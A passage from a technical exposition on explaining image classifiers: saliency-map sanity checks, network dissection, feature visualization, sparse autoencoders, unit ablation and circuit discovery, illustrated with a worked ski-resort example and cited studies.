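Since the theorem describes the worst case, real networks might be easier to explain. The researchers therefore tested five methods on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and five tabular datasets. On the images, all five methods did about as well as random guessing. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The image experiments treated single pixels as features and changed each by up to 10% of its range, so they provide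 little evidence about the effect of covering an entire region, which is how people normally use a heatmap.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result. Assigning one value to each feature can fail even for very simple functions if they contain a group of correlated features. The paper proposes assigning values to groups of features instead. This fits the earlier example of the snow and the chairlift, which raise a score only together.

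Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question precisely and then query the model directly. For example, they ask whether changing the values of a ten-pixel watermark by 5% would alter the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model detect such an effect with more than 90% probability and never raise a false alarm. That is many runs for one small watermark, but the guarantee holds in the worst case. Covering the whole watermark takes a single run but is a coarser test.

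### Small changes to the image

Several researchers have found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can alter its saliency map considerably while the prediction stays the same. Someone who wants to hide a classifier's reliance on a logo could in principle take advantage of this. Bodria and colleagues describe a measure of stability based on the ratio

L = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

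where e(x) is the map for image x and the maximum runs over similar images x′. A small L means that similar images have similar maps.

Stability is desirable but can't replace the other tests. A method that returned the same map for every image would be stable but useless. An unstable map may also be faithful, if the network switches to different evidence when the image changes slightly.

### A minimum set of checks

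The following checks require neither retraining nor boxes around the objects. The class score is preferable to the probability wherever it is available.

| Check | Procedure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Randomize the network from the output towards the input and remake the map, keeping positive and negative values apart. Use photographs with several objects. | The map marks the same region even when the whole network is random. |
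| Another class | Make a map for a class that the network rejects. | The two maps are almost identical, so neither explains why one class won. |
| Deletion and insertion | Compare the order of the map with several random orders, using at least two fills. | The curve is no better than a random order, or its advantage disappears with the second fill. |
| Direct covering | Cover the marked region, then several other regions of equal size. | The score falls just as much when the other regions are covered. |
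| Small changes | Add faint noise or shift the image by a few pixels, and keep the copies whose score hardly changes. | The brightest region moves to a different part of the picture. |

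## Labelling what an internal unit responds to

A saliency map that passes all these checks still does not show which visual pattern in the marked region mattered. The network's units may provide this information. The ski example assumed the name "snow" for a unit, but to justify such a name, an analyst has to compare the unit's activity with things people can recognize.

### Matching a unit with a concept

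The simplest approach is to run the network on thousands of photographs and look at the ones that excite a unit most. If they all show snow, the unit probably has something to do with snow. But this judgement is subjective, and it takes too long for hundreds of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it. Their method is also called network dissection, and the 2020 version by Bau and colleagues works as follows:

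1. Run the network on photographs from outside the training set and record the unit's feature maps, enlarged to the size of the images.
2. Find the threshold t that the unit's activation exceeds at 1% of all positions in all images.
3. In each image, mark the region where the activation is above t.
4. Mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears, using a segmentation network, which assigns pixels to objects, parts, materials and colours.
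5. Measure the overlap between the unit's regions and each concept's regions, and label the unit with the concept that overlaps best.

The measure of overlap is again intersection over union (IoU), calculated over the whole set of images:

IoU(k, v) = P[s(v, p) = 1 and f(k, p) > t(k)] / P[s(v, p) = 1 or f(k, p) > t(k)].

Here s(v, p) is 1 if concept v covers position p and 0 otherwise, and P is the share of all positions for which the condition holds. The 2017 version marked only the top 0.5% of activations and used outlines of 1,197 concepts from existing labelled datasets, so its scores can't be compared directly with the later ones.

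Suppose we run the invented network on 1,000 photographs, which gives 4,000 quarters. The snow unit's top 1% are then 40 quarters. If the threshold is 2.5, two of the 40 are the lower quarters of the ski photograph, with activations of 4 and 3. Three concepts might overlap with the 40 quarters like this:

| Concept | Quarters showing it | Marked quarters showing it | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
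| Snow | 100 | 35 | 105 | 33% |
| Mountain | 60 | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| White | 400 | 40 | 400 | 10% |

The unit receives the label "snow", but it may respond to bright white surfaces, since every marked quarter is white and five of them show no snow. The label "white" is rejected because it also applies to 360 unmarked quarters.

### The units of a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues applied the method to their VGG-16 scene classifier. They counted a unit as matching a concept only if the IoU was at least 4%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several of these concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit. The number of object classes was highest in the last layer, while the number of parts was highest two layers earlier, at 25.

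Unit 150, one of the airplane units, had an IoU of 9.0%. The training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane". To test the unit on new photographs from ImageNet, Bau and colleagues turned it into a simple classifier that labels a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation is above 23.4. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplanes it accepts and the share of other pictures it rejects, was 85.6%.

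The result is impressive for a single unit not trained to find airplanes, but it does not make the unit a reliable detector. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit classified 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of other pictures correctly, then in a set with one photograph per class it would identify about 1.7 of the two airplanes, but also mistake 144 of the 998 other pictures for airplanes. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so it does not show how often the unit would raise a false alarm in practice.

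### From overlap to "detector"

A cut-off of 4% sounds very low, but its meaning depends on how common the concept is. The unit always marks exactly 1% of all positions. If a concept covers 20% of them, even a unit that marks nothing else can reach an IoU of only 1/20, or 5%. The same arithmetic gives these values for rarer concepts:

| Share of positions the concept covers | IoU expected by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of the marked region that shows the concept at an IoU of 4% |
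|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 100% | 8% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 5% | 81% |

For a concept that covers 1% of positions, an IoU of 4% is eight times the chance level, yet 92% of the marked region shows something else. For a very common concept, the same IoU means that most of the region fits the label. The chance level also understates how easily a high score can arise by luck, because the method picks the best of 1,825 concepts. Anyone who relies on a label should therefore check the share of the marked region that fits it, as well as the IoU.

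The reference regions contain errors too. The segmentation network's mean IoU was only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so some of the disagreement between a unit and a concept may come from errors in the segmentation.

The label set also limits the result, because a unit that responds to a pattern missing from the list gets a low score or the label of a related pattern. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe a unit that people called "horizontal lines" but the method labelled "crosswalk". They also asked crowd workers whether the labels described the image patches that most strongly activated each AlexNet unit tested. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The test included only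 units that people had already found interpretable, 194 out of 256 in the last layer, so the labels for an entire layer are probably less accurate.

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white ellipsoids. Network dissection keeps only the best label, so it would describe at most half of such a unit's behaviour. An extension called Compositional Explanations instead searches for logical combinations of labels, such as "cat OR dog".

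The threshold also discards weak activations, even though the network uses them. In the ski photograph, the snow unit's activation of 1 at the upper right is below the threshold of 2.5 but still adds a point to the class score. If the tree unit's threshold were 3.5, the method would mark nothing for that unit in this photograph, although the unit contributes 2 of the 8 points. Clustered Compositional Explanations partly solves this by dividing a unit's activations into five ranges and labelling each one separately.

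Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts but do not represent them in single units. He holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. Overlap is relevant only to the first requirement, and Freiesleben considers the evidence weak even there. The best examples in *Network Dissection* reach an IoU of about 30%, and the paper does not explain its 4% cut-off. Only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass that cut-off. About a quarter of the concepts match at least one unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

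The low percentages are partly a product of the measure, as the table shows, so they are not his strongest evidence. The 37 airplane units are stronger evidence because they suggest that the network spreads the concept over many units. Bau and colleagues had themselves expected concepts to align often with combinations of units. They also report that the ranking of networks stays stable when the cut-off changes. This makes the method more trustworthy for comparing networks, but it does not help decide whether a particular unit deserves its label.

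Such comparisons give sensible results. Networks trained on scenes, which contain many objects, had units that matched more distinct concepts than the units of networks trained on ImageNet. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no units that matched colours, presumably because its input had none. Zhou and colleagues also followed single units during training, and one unit first matched "road" and later "airplane". A label therefore applies only to one set of weights, so an analyst has to repeat the labelling after further training.

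### Rotating the units

An earlier study had suggested that random mixtures of units match concepts as well as single units do, which would make labels for single units of little interest. To test this, Bau, Zhou and their colleagues treated the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer as a point in a space with one axis per unit. They then rotated the axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all the old ones.

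A rotation loses no information. Suppose we rotate the snow and tree units of the ski network by 45 degrees. The new units are (snow + tree)/√2 and (tree − snow)/√2, and their weights for "ski resort" are 1.06 and −0.35. At the lower left, where snow is 4 and tree is 0, the new activations are 2.83 and −2.83. They contribute 3 + 1 = 4 points to the score, the same as before. But the first new unit responds to both snow and trees, so neither label fits it well.

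In AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80% after a full rotation of the activations, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without, so the network could use the rotated activations almost as well as the originals.

This is the best evidence that the original units are special. Chance matches from the long list of concepts should be about as common after the rotation as before, so they cannot explain the drop. The experiment also shows that a network can be accurate without units that people can name. However, it compares the units only with random mixtures, and some carefully chosen mixtures might match concepts better. Sparse autoencoders, described below, are a way to look for such mixtures.

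### Images synthesized to excite a unit

Feature visualization synthesizes an image that strongly activates a unit, without needing a list of concepts or segmented images. It usually starts with random noise and uses the gradient to change the pixels step by step so that the unit's activation increases. Additional constraints keep the image from degenerating into noise, but they also influence what it looks like.

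The method is attractive because a synthetic image might isolate what activates a unit. Photographs that activate it may all show a dog's face, even if the unit responds only to the eye. However, Freiesleben points out that the synthetic image varies greatly with the starting image, the exact objective and the random seed. For one unit, three runs gave images in which people may recognize cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. He also warns that people tend to find familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures.

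*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. Each copy had a 90-by-90-pixel patch covering a different part. The researchers placed one patch to keep the unit's activation as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

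Most participants also saw nine reference images for the unit. These were synthetic images, the photographs that activated the unit most, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A control group saw no references. In each condition, 50 crowd workers completed 18 main trials each, and two of the researchers completed the trials as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
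|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images and ordinary photographs each improved the workers' accuracy by 7 percentage points. Even without references, people could often guess which patch hid something important. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. The results also varied widely between units, and accuracy for most units was close to chance or just above it. A patch of fixed size is a crude way to alter an image, so a finer test might favour synthetic images more. On this evidence, an analyst who already has the photographs that most excite a unit gains little from synthesizing images.

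Forced-choice tests of this kind need a control group, as a later study of a related task shows. In that task, people see images that excite a unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images excites it more. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a transformer, probably by ruling out the wrong answer. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 had ranked as the more interpretable of the two, with 83% compared with 80%, but ViT-B/32 exceeds its baseline by more.

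### Labels from language-image models

Newer methods use a model to write or choose the label. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to rate how well each word in a long list fits each photograph. It then picks the word whose ratings best follow the unit's activations. It therefore needs no segmented images, and its vocabulary can be extended by adding words to the list. MILAN trains a small language model to describe the inputs that activate a unit most, so its labels can be phrases such as "the top of a building". Linear Explanations describes a polysemantic unit as a weighted sum of concepts, for example 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

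Fluent labels can be wrong, and the usual test misses many errors. Researchers typically show people the images that excite a unit most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this does not test whether the unit responds to everything the label covers. "Animal" would get full marks for a unit that responds only to dogs. They propose using the correlation between activation and label over all N images:

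ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μ(a)) (cᵢ − μ(c)) / (σ(a) σ(c)).

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, cᵢ is the probability that the labelled concept is present, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. For the dog unit, photographs of cats and horses would lower the score for the label "animal".

Paying people to check every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for a single unit and label. Crowd workers were also wrong about 13% of the time, so if 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, one worker would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers mostly images that were likely to affect the correlation, and combined several workers' answers with Bayes' rule. This cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

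In a comparison on two vision models, Linear Explanations produced the best labels overall, ahead of newer methods based on large language models. One likely reason is that a weighted sum can describe moderate activations as well as strong ones, which raises its correlation score. A method that describes only the images that activate a unit most strongly has no information about the rest of the unit's range.

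The choice of measure matters as much for labelling units as for saliency maps. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether common measures penalize labels that miss some of the right images or include extra ones. Most failed at least one test. Balanced accuracy, for example, scored 98.65% on the test with missing images but 53.67% on the one with extra images.

*LINE* (2026) labels units automatically, using a language model and an image generator to refine each label over several rounds. According to the paper, the search may follow only one meaning of a polysemantic unit, and good generators may not exist for medical and satellite images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) examines whether contrastive examples improve labels, including for skin lesions.

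### Sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic units may arise because a network has to store more concepts than it has units. In that case, the better approach is to look for directions, that is, fixed mixtures of units that each correspond to one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns such directions from the activations of the network under study. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe its two steps:

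z = σ(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b.

The first step turns the activations x into a list z, whose entries, called latents, usually outnumber the units. The function σ sets most latents to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. The second step reconstructs the activations as x̂, a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its latent. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constant b to make x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse.

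Suppose snow adds 2 to the activation of one unit and 1 to that of another, while a dog adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Both units respond to snow and dogs, so neither has a satisfactory label. An autoencoder that learns the directions (2, 1) for snow and (1, 2) for dogs can describe the activations (4, 2) as twice the snow direction and none of the dog direction.

More latents are not always better. If the autoencoder also has the direction (1, 1), it can describe a photograph of a dog in the snow, whose activations are (3, 3), with one latent instead of two. Sparsity favours this solution, so the autoencoder learns a latent for "dog in snow". Researchers call this feature composition. One concept can also split across several latents. In a third kind of failure, a general latent stays inactive for special cases that other latents represent instead.

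Klotz and colleagues tested the autoencoder latents of CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained without labels, in two ways. They first matched latents with attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. They scored the matches with F1, which ranks them in the same order as IoU. Groups of up to three latents matched better than single ones, as would be expected if a concept is split across several latents. But all the autoencoders scored well below simple classifiers trained on the original activations, so the latents captured only part of the available information.

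The second test used an image generator to change a single attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. The latents for "spotted" should switch on, and those for "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so a perfect score is 1 − (−1) = 2. For one common type of autoencoder, matches on the bird photographs improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the additional matches must have come from latents responding to things that tend to occur with the attribute, rather than to the attribute itself.

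As a control, they repeated their measurements with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. In both cases, the score on edited images fell almost to zero, but the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a latent are to one another, hardly changed. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the Monosemanticity Score as its main measure of interpretability. The control averaged this score over all latents, a use it was not designed for, but a high average is weak evidence that training produced meaningful latents.

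Colin and colleagues instead asked people what they understood from the latents. They trained autoencoders on six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Participants studied example images and heat maps for a latent. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph, and others described it in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Four newer models of similar size, trained in other ways, scored between 71 and 79.7.

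The clicking task used RISE to determine the correct location, so the result is subject to the uncertainties of a perturbation map. Scoring the same clicks with another perturbation method ranked the models in broadly the same order. The written descriptions also favoured the transformer trained on labelled images. Participants were most confident when describing latents from DINOv2, although their descriptions of these latents agreed least with one another.

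## Removing units to test their effect on a class

A label such as "snow" describes when a unit is active but does not show whether the network uses the unit to recognize ski resorts. If the weight between the snow unit and "ski resort" were 0, the unit would still respond to the same photographs and keep its label, but it would contribute nothing to the class score.

Unit ablation tests whether the network uses a unit. The analyst forces the unit's output to zero and measures what the network loses. Bau and colleagues proceed roughly as follows:

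1. Choose a class and measure how well the intact network distinguishes it from all other classes.
2. Set one unit's activation to zero at every position of every photograph. Leave the rest of the network as it is, without retraining, since retraining would let other units take over.
3. Measure the accuracy for the class again. The loss is the unit's importance for that class.
4. Restore the unit and repeat the test for every other unit in the layer.
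5. Remove the most important units together and measure the accuracy on photographs that played no part in the ranking.

In the ski example, the rival class always scores 2, so removing one unit at a time has these effects:

| Removed unit | Score for "ski resort" | Probability | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.998 | Ski resort |
| Snow | 0 | 0.119 | Rival |
| Tree | 6 | 0.982 | Ski resort |
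| Water | 10 | 0.9997 | Ski resort |

The changes in the score equal the units' totals in the class activation map, as in the Ablation-CAM example. If a network has further layers after the feature maps, the analyst has to run the network to find these changes.

Accuracy is a coarser measure than the score. Removing the tree unit lowers the score by a quarter but does not change this photograph's label. It would change the label if the photograph had the same trees but "ski resort" led by only 1 point, so the unit's effect on accuracy appears only over many photographs.

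### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier. They ranked the units using training photographs, then measured the effect of removing sets of units using 100 validation photographs per class. For "ski resort" they used balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all classes is the share of photographs given the correct label out of 365, where guessing gives 0.27%.

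| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage from removing the top units. If the network correctly rejects nearly all photographs of other scenes, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognizes about 63% of the ski resorts. It would recognize about 28% without the top four units and about 7% without the top 20.

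The 77.7% balanced accuracy in the last row calls for more caution. With only 20 units left, the network gets almost every other class wrong, and it may well label many of those photographs "ski resort". The score could mean that it gives this label to 56% of ski resorts and 1% of other scenes, or to 95% of ski resorts and 40% of other scenes. The 20 units evidently carry most of the information needed to tell ski resorts from other scenes, but they are not a usable classifier on their own.

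The pattern holds for the other classes too. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes in turn, balanced accuracy fell to 53.0% on average. It fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points when they kept only those 20 units. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units improved accuracy.

Each of the 365 classes has 20 top units, which makes 7,300 places shared among 512 units, so an average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. The classes therefore share units, in different combinations. Bau and colleagues also found that units among the top four for many classes matched their concepts better, measured by IoU, than units that were important to one class or none. A plausible reason is that patterns such as snow or beds occur in several kinds of scene and have names, while a unit that matters to only one class might respond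 to a peculiar mixture without a name.

Adversarial attacks provide further evidence that the ranking of units by ablation is meaningful. Such an attack changes an image so slightly that people don't notice, but the network gives it a wrong label. An attack that made the network label a ski resort a "bedroom" weakened the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and strengthened those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the new one. This evidence is fairly independent because the attack did not use the ranking.

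However, ablation does not confirm a unit's label. If the "snow" unit actually responded to bright white surfaces, removing it would harm the recognition of ski resorts just as much. Ablation tests whether the unit's response matters to the class, so the analyst still needs labelling to find out what the unit responds to.

### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether units that respond mainly to one class deserve special attention. They measured the selectivity of a unit as

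selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 2 on ski resorts and 0.5 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The value is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in the test loss, a measure of error over all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others.

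Other results were consistent with this. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels were more sensitive to removing units than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that performed best on new images were less affected by removing units than the five that performed worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand networks may be misleading. They cautioned that their results might not extend to feature detectors, because they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow.

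Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy for each class. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

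The two sets of results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of photographs. A fall of 0.2 points in the average of 365 classes is a total fall of about 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points, and the rest is spread over the other classes, some of which gain slightly. A unit that helps every class a little can therefore matter more for overall accuracy than one that helps two classes a lot.

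Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but did more damage to the class that suffered most. The concepts that matched a unit also helped to predict which class would suffer most. A simple classifier trained on three networks picked the right class for 38.67% of the units in two others, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. As a control, the researchers removed random mixtures of units. This hurt particular classes less than removing single units did, so single units were more specialized.

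For someone who wants to know why a photograph was labelled "ski resort", the accuracy for that class is the more relevant measure. However, the largest loss among many classes is partly due to chance. Suppose removing a unit has no systematic effect, but in each class of 200 photographs it turns about five right answers wrong and about five wrong answers right. Among 365 classes, the largest loss would then be nearly 5 percentage points.

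Zhou and colleagues measured all accuracies on the same validation photographs, so the largest losses they found are partly due to this luck. Bau and colleagues avoided the problem for sets of units by ranking the units on one group of photographs and testing their removal on another. Luck of this size cannot explain a loss of 23 or 50 points, but it may explain part of the smaller losses.

Freiesleben finds the reply unconvincing. He puts the typical loss in class performance at about 8% and treats the 50% as an extreme case, which is a fair warning against judging by the best examples. He also expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's "airplane" units would only slightly impair its recognition of airplanes, but this is a guess, and the results of removing groups of units make it doubtful. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced a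 class's accuracy. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets had almost no effect. Because they chose the units by their effect on accuracy and not by their labels, only a direct test could show the effect of removing the 37 airplane units.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation cannot show whether networks need selective units at all, because it tests only what a finished network uses. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos discouraged selectivity during training. The networks did not need it, and in some cases learning it made them worse. This is a good reason not to expect selective units in every network, but a network that has learned a snow unit may still use it.

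### The value that replaces the activation

Setting a unit to zero can exaggerate its importance if its activation is rarely zero. With a ReLU, zero seems the natural replacement value because the unit outputs zero wherever its feature is absent. If a unit's activation is always between 5 and 6, however, the later layers have adapted to a constant of at least 5. Setting the unit to zero also removes this constant, so the network may fail even though the unit provided little information about the photograph.

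Two alternatives are to use the unit's mean activation over many photographs, or to copy its feature map from another, randomly chosen photograph. Suppose the snow unit's activations add up to 8 in three out of eight photographs and to 0 in the other five. Its mean total is then 3. The three replacements have different effects on the ski photograph, where "ski resort" needs more than 2 points to win:

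| Replacement for the snow unit | Score for "ski resort" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Rival |
| Mean | 3 | Ski resort |
| Copy from a random photograph | 8 or 0 | Ski resort in 3 of 8 cases, otherwise rival |

Choosing a replacement for a unit's activations is much like choosing the fill for a covered image region. Setting them to zero tests what would happen if the unit had detected no snow. Using the unit's mean activation or a copy of its activations from a random photograph removes its information about this particular photograph. However, the mean may produce a faint activation at every position, a pattern that no real photograph causes. The random copy is a realistic pattern for that unit, although it may not fit the activations of the other units.

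On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units and found that replacing feature maps with their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments. Zero is therefore a reasonable default for similar networks, but a claim about a particular unit is safer if it holds for at least two replacement values.

### Redundant units and groups

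A network can contain several units that do nearly the same job. Suppose the ski network had two identical snow units, each with a weight of 0.5, instead of one with a weight of 1. Removing either would leave a score of 4, and the label would stay "ski resort". Removing both would leave a score of 0. Testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither unit was important, just as covering one of two snowy quarters suggested that neither quarter was important.

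Removing a group of units can reduce accuracy by much more than the sum of the drops from removing each unit alone. It can also reduce it by less, because accuracy cannot fall much below chance. Removing the first four units lowered balanced accuracy for "ski resort" by 17.4 points, and removing the next 16 lowered it by only another 10.5, partly because it had little room left to fall.

How much a single unit matters also depends on how the network was trained. Dropout switches off random units during training, which prevents the network from relying too heavily on any one. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing single units afterwards harmed the recognition of individual classes much less. Fewer units matched a concept, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower. If removing a unit from such a network has little effect, the information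 may be spread over many units, so the concept may still be important.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) accounts for groups of units by calculating Shapley values for units instead of image regions. Removing the ten filters with the highest values, out of 17,216 in an Inception-v3 network, reduced overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

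The *Neuron Shapley* result looks very different from the ski-resort experiment, where removing 20 units lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Those 20 units came from the last convolutional layer and were the most important for one class, whereas *Neuron Shapley* searched the entire network for units that matter to overall performance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units were important for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some for none. An analyst who studies one class should therefore check how removing its most important units affects other classes, because removing a generally useful unit reveals little about what is specific to ski resorts.

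### Sparse features and circuits

The same test works for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Sharma (*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained one on the last feature maps of a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder had 8,192 latents to represent the 768 units in those maps. Sharma chose eight latents that seemed to respond to recognizable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

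| Change | Average drop in the score of the correct class | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of similar size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero at the patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the region had about 46 times the effect of removing the latent from the whole image. Sharma infers that the classifier's evidence is spread over many latents and positions. The comparison is uneven, though, because blurring alters everything in up to nine cells of the grid, while the ablation removes only one of 8,192 latents. If the autoencoder split "landing gear" across several latents, they would have to be removed together to show how much landing gear matters. Still, a latent can have a convincing label and mark an important region while contributing almost nothing to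 the decision by itself.

Other researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components (units or directions) that together carry out a function. One way to trace a circuit is to ablate a feature in one layer and see which feature in the next layer changes most. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a circuit that begins with features for animals facing left and right and ends with features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed the circuits it had found in a CLIP transformer, which lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 when the same number of random components were removed.

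Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for connections instead of components. In a transformer, each attention head and each processing block adds its output to a running sum that later components read. A connection is the contribution of one component to the input of a later one. Removing a component would affect everything that reads from it, whereas removing a connection affects only one reader. Their method, Vi-CD, works as follows:

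1. Take 128 photographs of a class that the network labels correctly, and make a copy of each in which an inpainter has replaced the object with background.
2. Run the network on both versions and store the contributions of all components.
3. In the run on the original photograph, replace what one connection carries with its value from the altered copy.
4. If the score for the class hardly changes, leave the replacement in place and drop the connection from the circuit. Otherwise, restore the original value.
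5. Continue until every connection has been tested.

On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections still recognized their own class almost perfectly. The best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

This measure counts only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that gave every photograph the same label would also score well. Żukowska and colleagues partly answer this concern by reporting that combined circuits for different classes can distinguish between those classes. The replacement values are another limitation. Because the background is the same in both versions, connections that carry only background information can drop out of the circuit without any effect. The method is therefore badly suited to discovering, for example, that a classifier recognizes cows by the grass.

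Circuits found from different photographs of the same class also differed, with an IoU between 0.6 and 0.8 for their connections. The researchers interpret this as redundancy, where several sets of connections can do the same job. Some of the difference could also come from the search, since the result of removing connections one by one can depend on the order of removal and the sample of photographs.

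Żukowska and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from using circuits to change a model's behaviour. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to an image so that the model names the word instead of the object. They found the circuits for 13 such words in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and calculated the direction in which the added word shifted each component's output. They then subtracted this direction during normal use. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

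Accuracy on unaltered images fell more in the case of words placed in a frame around the image, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection, so the improvement depended on which connections the researchers had chosen.

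## Region maps and unit evidence on the same image

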